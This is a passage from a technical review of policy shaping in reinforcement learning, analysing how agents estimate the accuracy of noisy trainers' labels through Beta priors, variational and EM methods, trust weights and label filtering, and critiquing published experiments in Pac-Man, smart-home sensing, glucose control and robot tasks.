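Suppose two states have two actions each, and in each state the trainer has given one action four "right" labels and one "wrong". Experience gives the labelled action a probability of 0.9 in the first state and 0.5 in the second. The prior for C is uniform, Beta(1,1).

| Round | Mean of C | Labelled action is best, first state | Labelled action is best, second state |
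|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.900 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.992 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.996 | 0.97 |
| Limit | 0.74 | 0.997 | 0.97 |

EM on the second state alone would stay at 0.5, because the labels there fit a good trainer and a bad one equally well. Pooling the two states breaks this tie, because the agent's knowledge about the first state suggests that the trainer is good, which makes the praise in the second state believable.

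But the final probabilities are much too confident. Averaging exactly over C gives 0.78 for the second state and leaves the first at 0.90. The approximation treats the trainer's accuracy and the quality of the actions as independent, so it does not account for the possibility that the trainer is usually wrong and both praised actions are bad.

Unlike the running average, this method recounts all the labels with the latest π_R each time it runs. Each label therefore counts once, however often the agent revisits the state, and an early misjudgement disappears when the agent learns better. However, the method doesn't discount states the agent hasn't learned. In the first round, the second state adds 2.5 to both counts, which lowers the mean of C from 0.67 to 0.60.

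### What the prior costs

In their experiments, Erskine and colleagues use the prior Beta(90,10) for every trainer. This is equivalent to having already checked 100 labels and found 90 correct, and it puts C between about 0.83 and 0.95 with 95% probability. The simulated trainers in their grid games had accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only 0.9 is within that range.

A strong prior has real advantages. It gives labels a large influence from the first day of training, it keeps a few odd labels from throwing the estimate about, and it favours the accurate trainer when the labels fit two opposite ones. The cost is that the agent is slow to recognise a bad trainer. Suppose somebody told the agent all the best actions, so that it could score every label exactly. After n labels from the trainer with C = 0.3, the mean would be

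(90 + 0.3n) / (100 + n)

which falls to 0.5 only at n = 200. Up to that point the agent would treat this trainer's praise as a recommendation. For any trainer with C below one half, the number of labels needed is (a₀ − b₀)/(1 − 2C).

It may take more than 200, because the agent judges the labels using probabilities that those labels have influenced. Suppose this trainer labels a bad action ten times in a state with two actions and praises it seven times. At the prior's label weight, the net count of 4 gives odds of about 7,900 to 1 that the action is the better one. Unless experience favors the other action at least as strongly, the agent counts the seven "right" labels as correct and the three "wrong" ones as mistakes, and its estimate moves toward 0.7 instead of 0.3.

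How easily experience can outweigh the prior depends on how the agent computes π_R. The agents in Erskine and colleagues' grid games explored with Boltzmann probabilities at a temperature of 1.5. If these probabilities serve as π_R, a difference of 13.5 points between the two Q-values would cancel odds of 7,900 to 1. That is a small difference in their Pac-Man game, where a win or a loss is worth hundreds of points. If π_R were closer to uniform, or the task's rewards were small, a prior this strong could keep the agent trusting a bad trainer for a long time.

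#### Uncertainty that adds weight

Erskine and colleagues expect a distribution over C to make the method more robust than a single estimate when labels are sparse. One would then expect a label from a trainer of uncertain accuracy to count for less. It counts for slightly more. Before any labels arrive, the weight is

ψ(90) − ψ(10) = 4.494 − 2.252 ≈ 2.24

whereas a trainer known to have C = 0.9 has a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Each label multiplies the odds by 9.4 instead of 9.

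This happens because step 4 averages the logarithms, and ln(C/(1−C)) rises more and more steeply as C approaches 1. Possible values of C above 0.9 therefore raise the average weight by more than possible values below 0.9 lower it. A weaker prior with the same mean makes the effect larger, as this table shows. The last column assumes, as above, that the agent knows the best actions.

| Prior | Mean of C | Digamma weight | One label multiplies the odds by | Same, using the mean of C | Labels before a trainer with C = 0.3 drops to 0.5 |
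|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(90,10) | 0.90 | 2.24 | 9.4 | 9 | 200 |
| Beta(9,1) | 0.90 | 2.72 | 15 | 9 | 20 |
| Beta(17,5) | 0.77 | 1.30 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 30 |
| Beta(2,1) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 2 | 3 |

If a designer is less sure that trainers are 90% accurate and therefore replaces Beta(90,10) with Beta(9,1), the agent trusts each early label more. Any robustness the method has comes from the prior's imaginary labels, which keep the estimate from moving much, and not from trusting individual labels less.

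Taking the logarithm of the average accuracy, instead of the average of the logarithms, removes the extra weight. The label weight then becomes ln((a₀ + k)/(b₀ + m)), with no digamma function. In *Variational Inference for Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Peng and Ihler used both versions to combine labels from online workers and found mostly similar error rates. In policy shaping, taking the logarithm of the average gives a weight of 2.20 under both Beta(90,10) and Beta(9,1), which makes it the better default. Unlike exact averaging over C, though, it still treats repeated labels as independent evidence.

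#### Which prior to use

Liu and colleagues report that the performance of their algorithms "critically depends" on the prior. Beta(2,1), which mildly favours accurate workers, did surprisingly well even when it was far from the true distribution of worker accuracy. Symmetric priors such as Beta(1,1) did worse with few labels per task, because they give no reason to prefer a set of answers over its exact opposite. In policy shaping, π_R can provide one, but only after the agent has learned something from reward.

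Beta(2,1) is therefore a sensible choice when nothing is known about a trainer. Once some of the trainer's labels have been checked, the result should replace it. For example, 16 correct labels out of 20 give Beta(17,5). A designer should have about 100 checked labels to justify using Beta(90,10).

With many trainers, the program can also estimate the prior. Liu and colleagues describe a procedure that alternates between inferring the answers and adjusting a₀ and b₀ to fit the workers' records. Four or five trainers are probably too few for this.

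Changing the approximation can reduce the dependence on the prior. Belief propagation replaces the updates above with messages passed back and forth between workers and tasks. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Learning from Crowds with Belief Propagation*, combined each approach with neural networks and found belief propagation more robust to a wrong prior.

A better prior won't help if one accuracy per trainer is the wrong model. Liu and colleagues tested their methods on 108 bird pictures that 39 workers had labeled as one of two similar species. The methods with one accuracy per worker all did poorly, while those with a separate accuracy for each species did much better. Policy shaping could likewise give each trainer separate Beta distributions for accuracy on the best action and on the others.

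### Choosing a design and setting its constants

The running average suits a small device or a trainer whose accuracy changes. It stores two numbers per trainer besides the label counts, and each update involves only the current state. The designer has three things to set:

- The decay ζ should be 1 − 1/n for a memory of n updates. A value of 0.98 suits a trainer who may change within a few games, and 0.995 (200 updates) suits a steadier one.
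- The starting C should come from a test if there was one. Starting at 0.5 gives labels no influence until the agent has learned enough to judge them, so the trainer can't help during the early period when help is most useful.
- The starting λ sets how firmly the agent holds on to that first value. It has to be on the same scale as λ_sa, which depends on the size of the rewards. If typical Q-values in a state add up to 100 and the state has five labels, λ_sa is 500, and a starting λ of 5,000 is worth ten such updates.

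The variational method suits a group of trainers who have each given few labels, because the prior on each trainer's accuracy compensates for the missing evidence. It takes more computation, since every round goes through all the labelled states. Running it once per game instead of once per step keeps the computation manageable, and fits how Erskine and colleagues ask for labels after an episode ends.

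Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2019), in *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification*, offer a faster alternative for yes-or-no questions. When a new label arrives, their fast version re-estimates that worker's accuracy from the current answers and adds the label's weight to the question it concerns. In their simulations it ran about as fast as a majority vote, while methods that make repeated passes over the data were orders of magnitude slower. However, it never updates a label's weight afterwards. If a trainer looks 90% accurate at first and later turns out to be guessing, the early labels keep their old weight. An agent could correct these weights by occasionally running the full variational method.

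No method can learn much about a trainer from a few labels. Manino and colleagues simulated workers who gave ten labels each, and found that both EM and the mean-version of the variational method fell behind other methods as labels per task increased, because they could not estimate the workers' accuracies without bias. Accuracy is easier to estimate for a single trainer who labels hundreds of moves, provided the agent knows enough about those moves to judge the labels.

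As published, the variational method gives old labels as much weight as new ones, so its estimate adjusts slowly when a trainer improves or gets tired. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) develops a version for contributors whose performance changes, using data from volunteers who helped find supernovae. A simpler remedy is to shrink the Beta counts a little before adding each new observation. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) does this to track how often a learning system succeeds at a task. It multiplies both counts by a factor ρ below 1, then adds 1 to the first count after a success or to the second after a failure.

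With ρ = 0.99, this gives the estimate of a trainer's accuracy a memory of about 100 labels, and the prior fades along with the old evidence. If the agent knew the best actions, the estimate for the trainer with C = 0.3 would fall from the Beta(90,10) prior's mean of 0.9 to 0.5 after about 110 labels instead of 200. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* also lowers ρ when the system's policy has changed a lot since the last observation. This could suit human trainers, who often change what they praise as the agent improves.

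## How well the estimators have worked in tests

A good test of an estimator would compare three agents that receive the same labels: one with a wrong fixed Ĉ, one that estimates C, and one that knows the true C. Comparing the first two shows how much estimating C helps, and comparing the last two shows how much worse it is than knowing C. The experimenters also need to know each trainer's true C to check the estimates. Researchers have published three sets of experiments on the methods described above, in 2019, 2021 and 2025. The first tested only the agent that estimates C. The other two tested all three kinds, but an agent had the true value only when C happened to equal the fixed Ĉ of 0.8.

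### Two sensors as trainers

In 2019 Yamagata and colleagues tested the running average on recordings from SPHERE, a smart-home research project. Ten people had followed the same script in a house while wearing a motion sensor on the wrist, and annotators had marked 20 activities, such as walking, sitting and standing up. Every five seconds, or 240 times in each 20-minute episode, the agent chose between two sets of features to compute. One set contained the mean, minimum, maximum and number of zero crossings of the motion signal. The other took more computation and added quartiles, histograms and spectral features.

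The agent received no reward until the end of the episode, when it got

r = −λ·p_e − (P/P_tgt)²

Here p_e is the error rate in recognising activities, P is the electric charge the wristband used, and λ, which sets how much errors matter, was 1. The target P_tgt was 16.7 millicoulombs, the amount available per episode if 10 milliampere-hours of battery must last 30 days. Q-learning received a single number for 240 choices, which gave it very little information about any one of them, so labels could help a lot.

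The infrared sensors and the depth cameras that served as trainers each had a classifier that predicted the current activity. If its prediction matched the one from the low-power features, the trainer labelled the low-power set "right" and the high-power set "wrong". If it matched only the prediction from the high-power features, and the wristband was still below its power target, the trainer labelled the high-power set "right". Otherwise it gave no label. The second check needs the high-power features even when the agent has chosen the low-power ones. That is easy with recordings, but a wristband in use would have to spend the power that the low-power features were meant to save.

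The agent with trainers learned faster than plain Q-learning and reached a higher final reward. Always choosing the low-power features earned about the same reward as Q-learning did after 10,000 episodes. Choosing features at random kept the reward near −155, with slightly fewer recognition errors than the agent with trainers but more than twice the power consumption. Q-learning eventually used less power than the agent with trainers, but its error rate rose and was close to that of the low-power features alone after about 15,000 episodes. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that the error rate varied too much for Q-learning to learn the benefit of the high-power features.

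These results don't show whether estimating C helped. Unlike the Q-learning agent, the agent with trainers received labels and estimated their accuracy. No agent received the same labels with a fixed Ĉ, so the whole gain might have come from the labels alone.

No one could check the estimates of C, because the researchers had no independently known optimal policy for this task and therefore no true C to compare them with. The estimates rose as the agent learned, and those for the depth cameras ended slightly above those for the infrared sensors. That order is plausible because cameras capture more information, and the researchers argue that the small gap would have been hard to guess beforehand. But a camera that always recognised the activity could still have a low C. It would give positive feedback for using the high-power features whenever only they gave the right answer and the power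 target allowed them, whether or not avoiding one error was worth the power. The cameras and infrared sensors presumably didn't improve during training, so the rise in the estimates suggests that the early ones were too low.

### Eight trainers of known accuracy

In 2021, Yamagata and colleagues checked the estimates in a 5×5 Pac-Man game using simulated trainers, whose true accuracy is known. They trained an oracle with Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, confirmed that it always cleared the board, and treated its preferred action in each state as correct. Each simulated trainer labelled a fifth of the agent's actions (L = 0.2) and made mistakes at its own rate. The main experiment had eight trainers with C spread uniformly from 0.2 to 0.9, and the results are averages over 200 runs of 2,000 episodes each.

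All eight estimates converged to the true values. The running average tends towards the raw agreement rate between agent and trainer, so this implies that the agent became right about nearly all the states that mattered. That is easier here than in most tasks because the game is small and the oracle had learned it by the same algorithm as the agent, so the two would eventually agree about which actions were best. Averaging over 200 runs can also hide errors in the estimates from single runs, which matters to a designer who will train only one agent.

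The agent that estimated C clearly outperformed both plain Q-learning and an agent that assumed Ĉ = 0.8 for all eight trainers. The two agents with trainers differed only in how they set Ĉ, so comparing them measures the benefit of estimation.

The benefit could be large because an agent that knows each trainer's C can reverse the labels of the bad trainers and ignore the one who guesses. If the eight values were 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9, a label on the best action would add 0.53 to its log-odds on average for such an agent. An agent that gives every trainer the same weight in effect listens to one trainer who is right 55% of the time, the average of the eight values. Even with the correct weight for that trainer, a label would add only 0.02 on average, about 1/27 as much. The agent with Ĉ = 0.8 was at a further disadvantage because it gave the pooled labels about seven times the correct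 weight.

Yamagata and colleagues also trained agents with one trainer at a time. When the agent estimated C, it learned faster the further the trainer's accuracy was from 0.5, and trainers with C = 0.2 and C = 0.8 gave very similar results. The agent had therefore learned from reward that the first trainer was usually wrong and the second usually right. No fixed Ĉ would work for both, because any value that lets the agent use one trainer's feedback well makes it misinterpret the other's.

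The paper concludes that agents learned nearly as well with estimated values as they ideally would with the true ones. But in the runs it describes, the only agents that had the true value were those with Ĉ fixed at 0.8 and a trainer whose C was also 0.8. No agent in the eight-trainer experiment had all eight true values.

### Fixing the value at 0.8

Yamagata and colleagues repeated the single-trainer runs with Ĉ fixed at 0.8, and the agents did much worse when that value was badly wrong. The 2025 preprint that introduced the variational method describes a similar test in a Pac-Man game with two pellets and one ghost. Its agents also assumed an accuracy of 0.8, while the trainer's true accuracy was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Each result came from 50 runs of 1,000 episodes.

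Both papers present these results as learning curves and give few numbers in the text, so the table below is calculated from the Advise formula. It shows what an agent with Ĉ = 0.8 would conclude after ten labels on the best action if the trainer made exactly the expected number of mistakes. The odds compare that action with an unlabelled one.

| True C | Net label count | Agent's odds with Ĉ = 0.8 | Odds with the correct weight |
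|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +6 | 4,096 to 1 in favour | 4,096 to 1 in favour |
| 0.6 | +2 | 16 to 1 in favour | 2.25 to 1 in favour |
| 0.4 | −2 | 16 to 1 against | 2.25 to 1 in favour |
| 0.2 | −6 | 4,096 to 1 against | 4,096 to 1 in favour |

Wrong values of Ĉ did much more harm in these tests than in the 2013 experiment, where an overestimate even sped up learning. Part of the reason is that in 2013 the true value C and all three settings of Ĉ were above one half, so the agents always read the labels in the right direction. In the later tests C varied, and the agent read every label backwards when the trainer's C was 0.4 or 0.2.

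Backward labels also had more time to accumulate in the later experiments. Suppose an agent in the 2021 game starts every episode in the same state and keeps taking the same bad action there, with a trainer whose C is 0.2. Over 2,000 episodes, it collects about 400 labels on that action, with about 240 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. With Ĉ = 0.8 and the temperature of 1.5 used in that experiment, this praise counts as much as a Q-value advantage of 499 points. A win is worth 500, so the agent would have great difficulty learning from experience that the action is bad.

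Whether the assumed value is on the correct side of one half doesn't fully explain the results. The 2025 researchers report poor performance whenever the assumed and true values differed, including for the trainer with C = 0.6. For that trainer, Ĉ = 0.8 is only an overestimate, as Ĉ = 1.0 was in 2013.

Overestimating C was fairly safe with the trainer in the 2013 test, who was accurate enough, but it isn't with a trainer who is right only 60% of the time. As shown earlier, a trainer with C = 0.8 has a 25% chance of ever overturning a correct 10-to-1 belief when Ĉ is close to 1. For a trainer with C = 0.6, the chance is already (0.4/0.6)², or 44%, at Ĉ = 0.8.

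#### Knowing the value beats estimating it

In the 2025 test, the agents that estimated C did well with all four trainers, but the best result came from the agent with a fixed Ĉ of 0.8 when the true value was also 0.8. A designer who already knows C can therefore get better results by fixing Ĉ at that value than by estimating it.

Part of that shortfall may come from the prior. If the researchers used Beta(90,10) here, as in their other grid games, the agent gave each early label from the trainer with C = 0.8 about 1.6 times the correct weight. Even if the agent had known which labels were correct, its estimate would have been 0.85 after 100 labels. A weaker prior, or one centred on 0.8, might have brought its performance closer to that of the agent that knew the value.

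The same prior would have caused more trouble with inaccurate trainers. Even with perfect scoring, the agent would have trusted a trainer with C = 0.2 for about 133 labels, and one with C = 0.4 for 400. A trainer who commented on five moves per game would supply 133 labels in 27 games, leaving the agent most of a 1,000-episode run to recover. Good performance over the whole run therefore doesn't show that estimation protected the agent at the start. In a task where early mistakes do serious harm, those first games could matter more than the rest.

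The 2025 test also doesn't show how accurate a fixed value must be to beat an estimate. The smallest mismatch tested was 0.2, between an assumed value of 0.8 and a true value of 0.6. A designer who has checked a sample of labels will often be off by less.

### Choosing which actions to label

Most of the 2025 results concern which of the agent's actions the trainers should label, rather than how well the estimators worked. The researchers compared three agents. One used Q-learning without labels, another received labels on randomly chosen actions from its recent episodes, and the third received labels on the actions whose quality was most uncertain.

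Besides Pac-Man, the tests included Taxi, in which the start and destination change from game to game, and four maps of Frozen Lake, in which the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. Four simulated trainers had C values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The scores for these games are areas under the learning curve, which are larger when an agent learns sooner.

The last task was to control the blood glucose of virtual people with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of preclinical trials for certain insulin treatments. Five trainers, with C values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, commented on about 10% of actions. The score was the percentage of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL during training, averaged over five runs of 2,000 episodes.

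| Task | No labels | Labels on random actions | Labels on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Glucose, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Glucose, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
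| Glucose, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

The difference between the last two columns is the benefit of asking about uncertain actions. It is largest where the agent has to pass through a few critical places, as on the hard Frozen Lake map, and almost zero in Taxi, which has many good routes. The difference between the first two columns is the benefit of labels. Both agents with trainers apparently estimated C, and no agent received the same labels with a fixed Ĉ, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of estimating C from that of the labels.

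An agent with a fixed value of C might have done quite well on these tasks. The four trainers in the games were right 65% of the time on average, so an agent that trusted them all equally would still have read the pooled labels in the right direction. By the same calculation as for the eight trainers of 2021, knowing each trainer's accuracy would have made a label worth about four times as much as treating the group as one trainer with C = 0.65, compared with 27 times in the 2021 experiment. Estimation may therefore have helped so much in 2021 largely because the trainers' average accuracy was barely above one half.

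Frozen Lake also shows how much the method can depend on its prior. The agent without labels scored almost nothing, which suggests that it hardly ever reached the goal and so learned very little from reward. The agent with labels therefore couldn't use its own experience to judge its trainers until their labels had guided it to the goal. Before then, it could rely only on the prior, which favoured accurate trainers, and on how well the trainers agreed with each other.

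In the glucose task, the trainers' stated accuracies may not be their true accuracies. The answers treated as correct came from BBController, an insulin controller, rather than from a policy that Q-learning had found to be optimal. A trainer who agreed with the controller 90% of the time had C = 0.9 only if the controller always chose the best of the six available doses.

The researchers could have isolated the effect of estimation by keeping the random choice of actions and running that agent with estimated values, with the same fixed Ĉ for every trainer, and with each trainer's true C.

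### Conditions that the tests left out

The labels in these experiments all came from sensors or programs, not people. The programs made independent mistakes at a constant rate. They didn't repeat a misjudgement each time a situation came up, respond too late, or become stricter as the agent improved, although human trainers may do all three. The 2021 results therefore don't show whether the method's decay factor helps when a trainer's accuracy changes.

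The simulated trainers were also equally accurate in every state. A real trainer might judge open spaces well and tight corners badly, and a single average would then overstate the value of labels in tight corners, where Pac-Man is most likely to die. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states, which could reveal a trainer who is unreliable only in certain situations, but they leave this to future work.

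All three experiments stored a separate Q-value for every state and action. The glucose simulator produces continuous readings, so the researchers divided glucose, carbohydrates, active insulin and time of day into ranges, giving 576 possible states. Finer ranges would describe the patient better but leave fewer labels for each state. The 2025 researchers name two next steps, collecting labels from people and using deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network.

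The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, and some of it is preliminary. Taku Yamagata worked on all three papers. He and his colleagues presented the 2021 work at a NeurIPS workshop on safe and robust control. The 2025 preprint describes its results as preliminary and states that its code will be released with the final published version. In November 2025, the recent publications listed on Yamagata's University of Bristol profile did not include a published version of the preprint or a successor to it.

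## Handling unknown trainer accuracy when states cannot be counted one by one

The tabular estimators store label counts for every state and action, so they need an agent that returns to the same states many times. A robot arm with continuous joint angles, or an agent that sees camera images, almost never visits exactly the same state twice. Nearly every label is then the only one for its state and action. Δ is +1 or −1 for the action just performed, but it is 0 in the new states the agent visits afterwards, so the feedback policy there is uniform and the labels have no effect.

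All three quantities in the tabular method need a replacement:

- Instead of Δ, the agent needs a prediction of what labels in similar states imply about the current one.
- For π_R, Bayesian Q-learning stores four numbers per state and action, which is no longer possible. A deep Q-network (DQN) can take its place, but its Q-values come without a measure of certainty.
- C is still one number per trainer, but single-action EM now has only one label to work with, and a single label drives its estimate towards 0 or 1.

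### Deep Policy Shaping

Deep Policy Shaping replaces the counts with a second neural network trained on the labels. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz give this network one output, y, for each action. This output stands for the probability that the action is optimal in the current state. The agent multiplies these outputs by the DQN's action probabilities, as in Advise.

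C enters through the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. If y is the probability that an action is optimal, the probability that the trainer calls it "right" is

y·C + (1−y)·(1−C)

and the probability of "wrong" is one minus this. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label that the trainer actually gave. Suppose the network puts y at 0.01 and the trainer then says "right". With C = 1, the slope of the loss is 100, and the label pulls hard on the network. With C = 0.8 the slope is about 3, because the label is probably a mistake.

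When states are discrete, this loss and the original policy shaping give a single label the same probability, but training with the loss leads to a different answer. Wei and colleagues' statement that the two match therefore holds only for the probability of a single label. With seven "right" labels and five "wrong" ones on one action and C = 0.8, the loss is lowest where the predicted share of "right" labels equals 7/12, which puts y at 0.64, while Advise gives 0.94. After one "right" label, the loss is lowest at y = 1 for any C above one half, while Advise gives 0.8 when C = 0.8. The differences arise because the formula in effect draws the action's quality again for every label. Repeated labels therefore don't add up as evidence, and an isolated label pushes the network towards certainty unless labels in nearby states counteract it.

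To guard against such overfitting, the method confines y to a band around 0.5 that narrows as training goes on, whatever the trainer's accuracy. At the fastest narrowing rate tested, the band runs from 0.13 to 0.87 after 10,000 steps, so labels can favour one action over another by at most 6.7 to 1.

The test task was Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that has to touch a target. The agent chose among five actions and received a reward of 1 only when it was very close to the target. A trained DQN acted as the trainer and labelled one action every ten steps for the first 10,000 steps, or about 1,000 labels. Wei and colleagues compared their agent with a plain DQN and with DQN-TAMER, which also learns a network from labels but has no parameter for their accuracy. They drew 100 random settings of the other parameters, because a designer with human trainers could rarely tune them. The table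 shows the average area under the learning curve, in millions.

| Share of labels correct | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER | DQN without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| 75% | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| 60% | 13.3 | 12.7 | 13.5 |

Deep Policy Shaping had statistically significant advantages only with perfect labels, where it outperformed the plain DQN by 16% and also beat DQN-TAMER. With the best of ten parameter settings, its 15% gain over the plain DQN at 75% label accuracy was also significant.

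In all of these runs, the researchers set C to the true share of correct labels. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) acknowledge in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* that the true value is unavailable in practice, and they leave tests with a wrong value to future work. Deep Policy Shaping replaces Δ but does not address an unknown C.

Training C along with the network would not work either. If the network can predict a given share of "right" labels with C = 0.8, it can predict the same share with C = 1 and a less extreme y. A flexible enough network therefore always fits the labels at least as well with C = 1, even if the trainer is poor. Estimating C requires information from outside the labels, as in the tabular case.

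### Trust based on agreement

Researchers had been using the agent's own experience to judge its trainer since well before Deep Policy Shaping. In a method from Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, the agent keeps its N best policies learned from reward, along with a performance score for each. It learns a separate policy from the person's feedback and measures how often this policy chooses the same action as each of the others. The weight of human feedback is the average match, in which better policies count for more:

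w_h = (sum of score × match) / (sum of scores)

Suppose three policies clear 200, 100 and 100 lines in Tetris and agree with the human policy on 70%, 50% and 40% of moves. The weight is then (140 + 50 + 40)/400, or 0.575. The agent multiplies the human feedback by this weight, adds the result to the feedback from the environment, and takes the action with the highest total.

Four people with little knowledge of the tasks trained the agents. In Tetris, whose board has about 2^200 possible states, the agent represented each state by 21 features such as column heights. The trainers gave feedback about twice per game. Averaged over 20 trials, the agents cleared significantly more lines than agents without feedback, and also more than agents whose weight on feedback shrank after every game. This last comparison suggests that a weight based on agreement can work better than one that shrinks on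 a fixed schedule.

The other task was Keepaway, a form of simulated football in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. People deliberately gave wrong feedback about one time in ten, and the agents still did better than those that received no feedback. They did best when the program spread each piece of feedback over the preceding moments, to allow for human reaction time. But Sridharan did not compare trainers of different accuracy, so the results don't show how well the weight follows a trainer's accuracy.

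In *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (Lin, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), the agent learns from images in a copy of Minecraft, and the trainer recommends actions before the agent moves. A component called the arbiter selects whether the agent takes a random action, follows the DQN or follows the advice. It uses two measures to choose between the DQN and the trainer.

One measure is the DQN's training loss l compared with the highest loss so far. The agent consults the trainer with probability

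1 / (1 − ½·ln(l/l_max))

which is 1 when the loss is at its highest and 0.30 when it has fallen to a hundredth of that. This is a measure of the agent's own progress and contains no information about the trainer.

The other measure, consensus, does depend on the trainer. It is a probability that the agent multiplies by 1.004 when the advice matches the DQN's choice and by 0.998 when it doesn't. A further factor, 1.001 below one half and 0.999 above it, pulls the value back towards the middle. (The printed formula takes the maximum of 1 and the old value, where a minimum was probably intended.)

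These constants determine the level that trust settles at. If the advice and the DQN agree on more than half of the steps, trust rises to about 1. If they agree on fewer than a sixth, trust falls towards 0, and at rates in between it stays around 0.5. Agreement rates of 55% and 95% therefore lead to nearly the same trust, although they would imply very different values of C.

The agents had to find an object in a maze, and each result is an average over 20 training sessions. With a perfectly accurate simulated trainer, they learned faster than a plain DQN on a hard map and about equally fast on an easy one. When the trainer was right only half the time, they did about as well as the plain DQN. Lin and colleagues could not show that consensus caused this robustness. Consensus slightly slowed learning with perfect advice, and with less accurate advice it seemed to cancel the trainer's benefit.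 A few sessions that ran out of time may have distorted those averages.

### Keeping, dropping or reversing single labels

A single trust value can't represent a trainer who is reliable in some states and not in others. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) note in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that most methods that allow for inaccurate advice still compute trust independently of the state. REPaIR, an exception presented in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020), is designed to assess each label separately using the scores of whole episodes.

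For each combination of state, action and label, REPaIR records the highest total reward of any episode that contained it. It then rescales these rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The trust in a "right" label is the rescaled reward, and the trust in a "wrong" label is one minus the rescaled reward. When REPaIR filters labels for policy shaping, it keeps those with a trust of at least 0.35, reverses those at or below 0.05, and drops the rest.

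In the simulated task, the agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then declare the job finished. It lost 1 point for each step, gained 100 for finishing correctly and lost 10 for finishing wrongly. The trainer was always right in some states and always wrong in the others. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues ran policy shaping with ten fixed values of Ĉ from 0.01 to 0.99, leaving out 0.5, and compared each with policy shaping plus REPaIR at Ĉ = 0.8. They averaged the results over 30 trials of 100 episodes.

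| States with correct labels | Fixed values that REPaIR beat | No significant difference | Fixed values that beat REPaIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 3 |

REPaIR did best when 40% of states had correct labels, where no single Ĉ suited the trainer. The other rows overstate its advantage, because five of the ten fixed values were below one half. When all labels were correct, those five values made the agent treat every label as its opposite. A designer who knows that the trainer is usually right would not consider them. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues found that performance was best when the trust setting matched the actual quality of the feedback.

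Using the best score also creates a problem when a mistake is small. The quickest solution in this task scores 94, and an agent that puts in an extra object and takes it out again scores 92. If the lowest best score on record is −10, the rescaled score is 0.98, and a correct "wrong" label on the extra object has a trust of only 0.02. REPaIR would turn that label into praise. Returns are good for detecting disastrous actions but poor for detecting small inefficiencies, which are often what a trainer is trying to correct.

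Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also used REPaIR on a robot arm that learned to grasp a cup. The labels came from a camera system, but the gripper sometimes blocked its view of the cup, and hid the cup completely in a quarter of the positions. The area under the learning curve was 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 with Ĉ = 0.8 and 1,027 with Ĉ = 0.2. With five runs of each, these differences were not significant. REPaIR stores a score for each state and action, so it would need a network of its own to handle images. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

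*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) filters labels with a neural network and uses no reward. The network first learns from a small set of correctly labelled examples. It then predicts the label for each action in a batch of the trainer's feedback, and the program ranks the trainer's labels by how well they fit the predictions. If 30% of labels are wrong, the program keeps the 70% that fit best. It also reverses some of the worst-fitting labels, then trains both the agent and the network on the kept and reversed labels.

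The tasks were Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Door Key (finding a key and opening a door) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft). A program supplied the labels and reversed 30% or 40% of them at random. Over ten runs per setting, in every task, the full method beat an agent that learned from the unfiltered labels. But with 40% of the labels reversed, it fell short of the score that counts as a successful landing in Lunar Lander.

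The correctly labelled set needed 20 or 25 examples in Cart Pole but 150 in Lunar Lander. When Li and colleagues made 10% or 20% of those initial labels wrong, the method still worked in Cart Pole, but at 30% its performance began to drop. The network also had to keep learning. With 25 initial examples and 30% wrong labels, continued training raised the share of correct labels among those kept to about 95%, while a network that stopped learning got worse as the agent reached new states.

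CANDERE-COACH assumes that the designer knows the share of wrong labels, which is 1 − C. The designer could measure it before training by having the trainer label the clean examples.

### Trust weights and probabilities

None of these five methods estimates the probability that a label is correct.

| Method | What it learns about the trainer | Evidence it uses | Role of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Nothing | None | The designer supplies it |
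| Sridharan | One weight for all feedback | Match with the best policies learned from reward | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Probability of listening | Match with the DQN's current choice | None |
| Kessler Faulkner and colleagues | Whether to keep, drop or reverse each label | Best episode scores | Fixed at 0.8 after filtering |
| Li and colleagues | Which labels are probably wrong | A network trained on clean examples | The designer supplies 1 − C |

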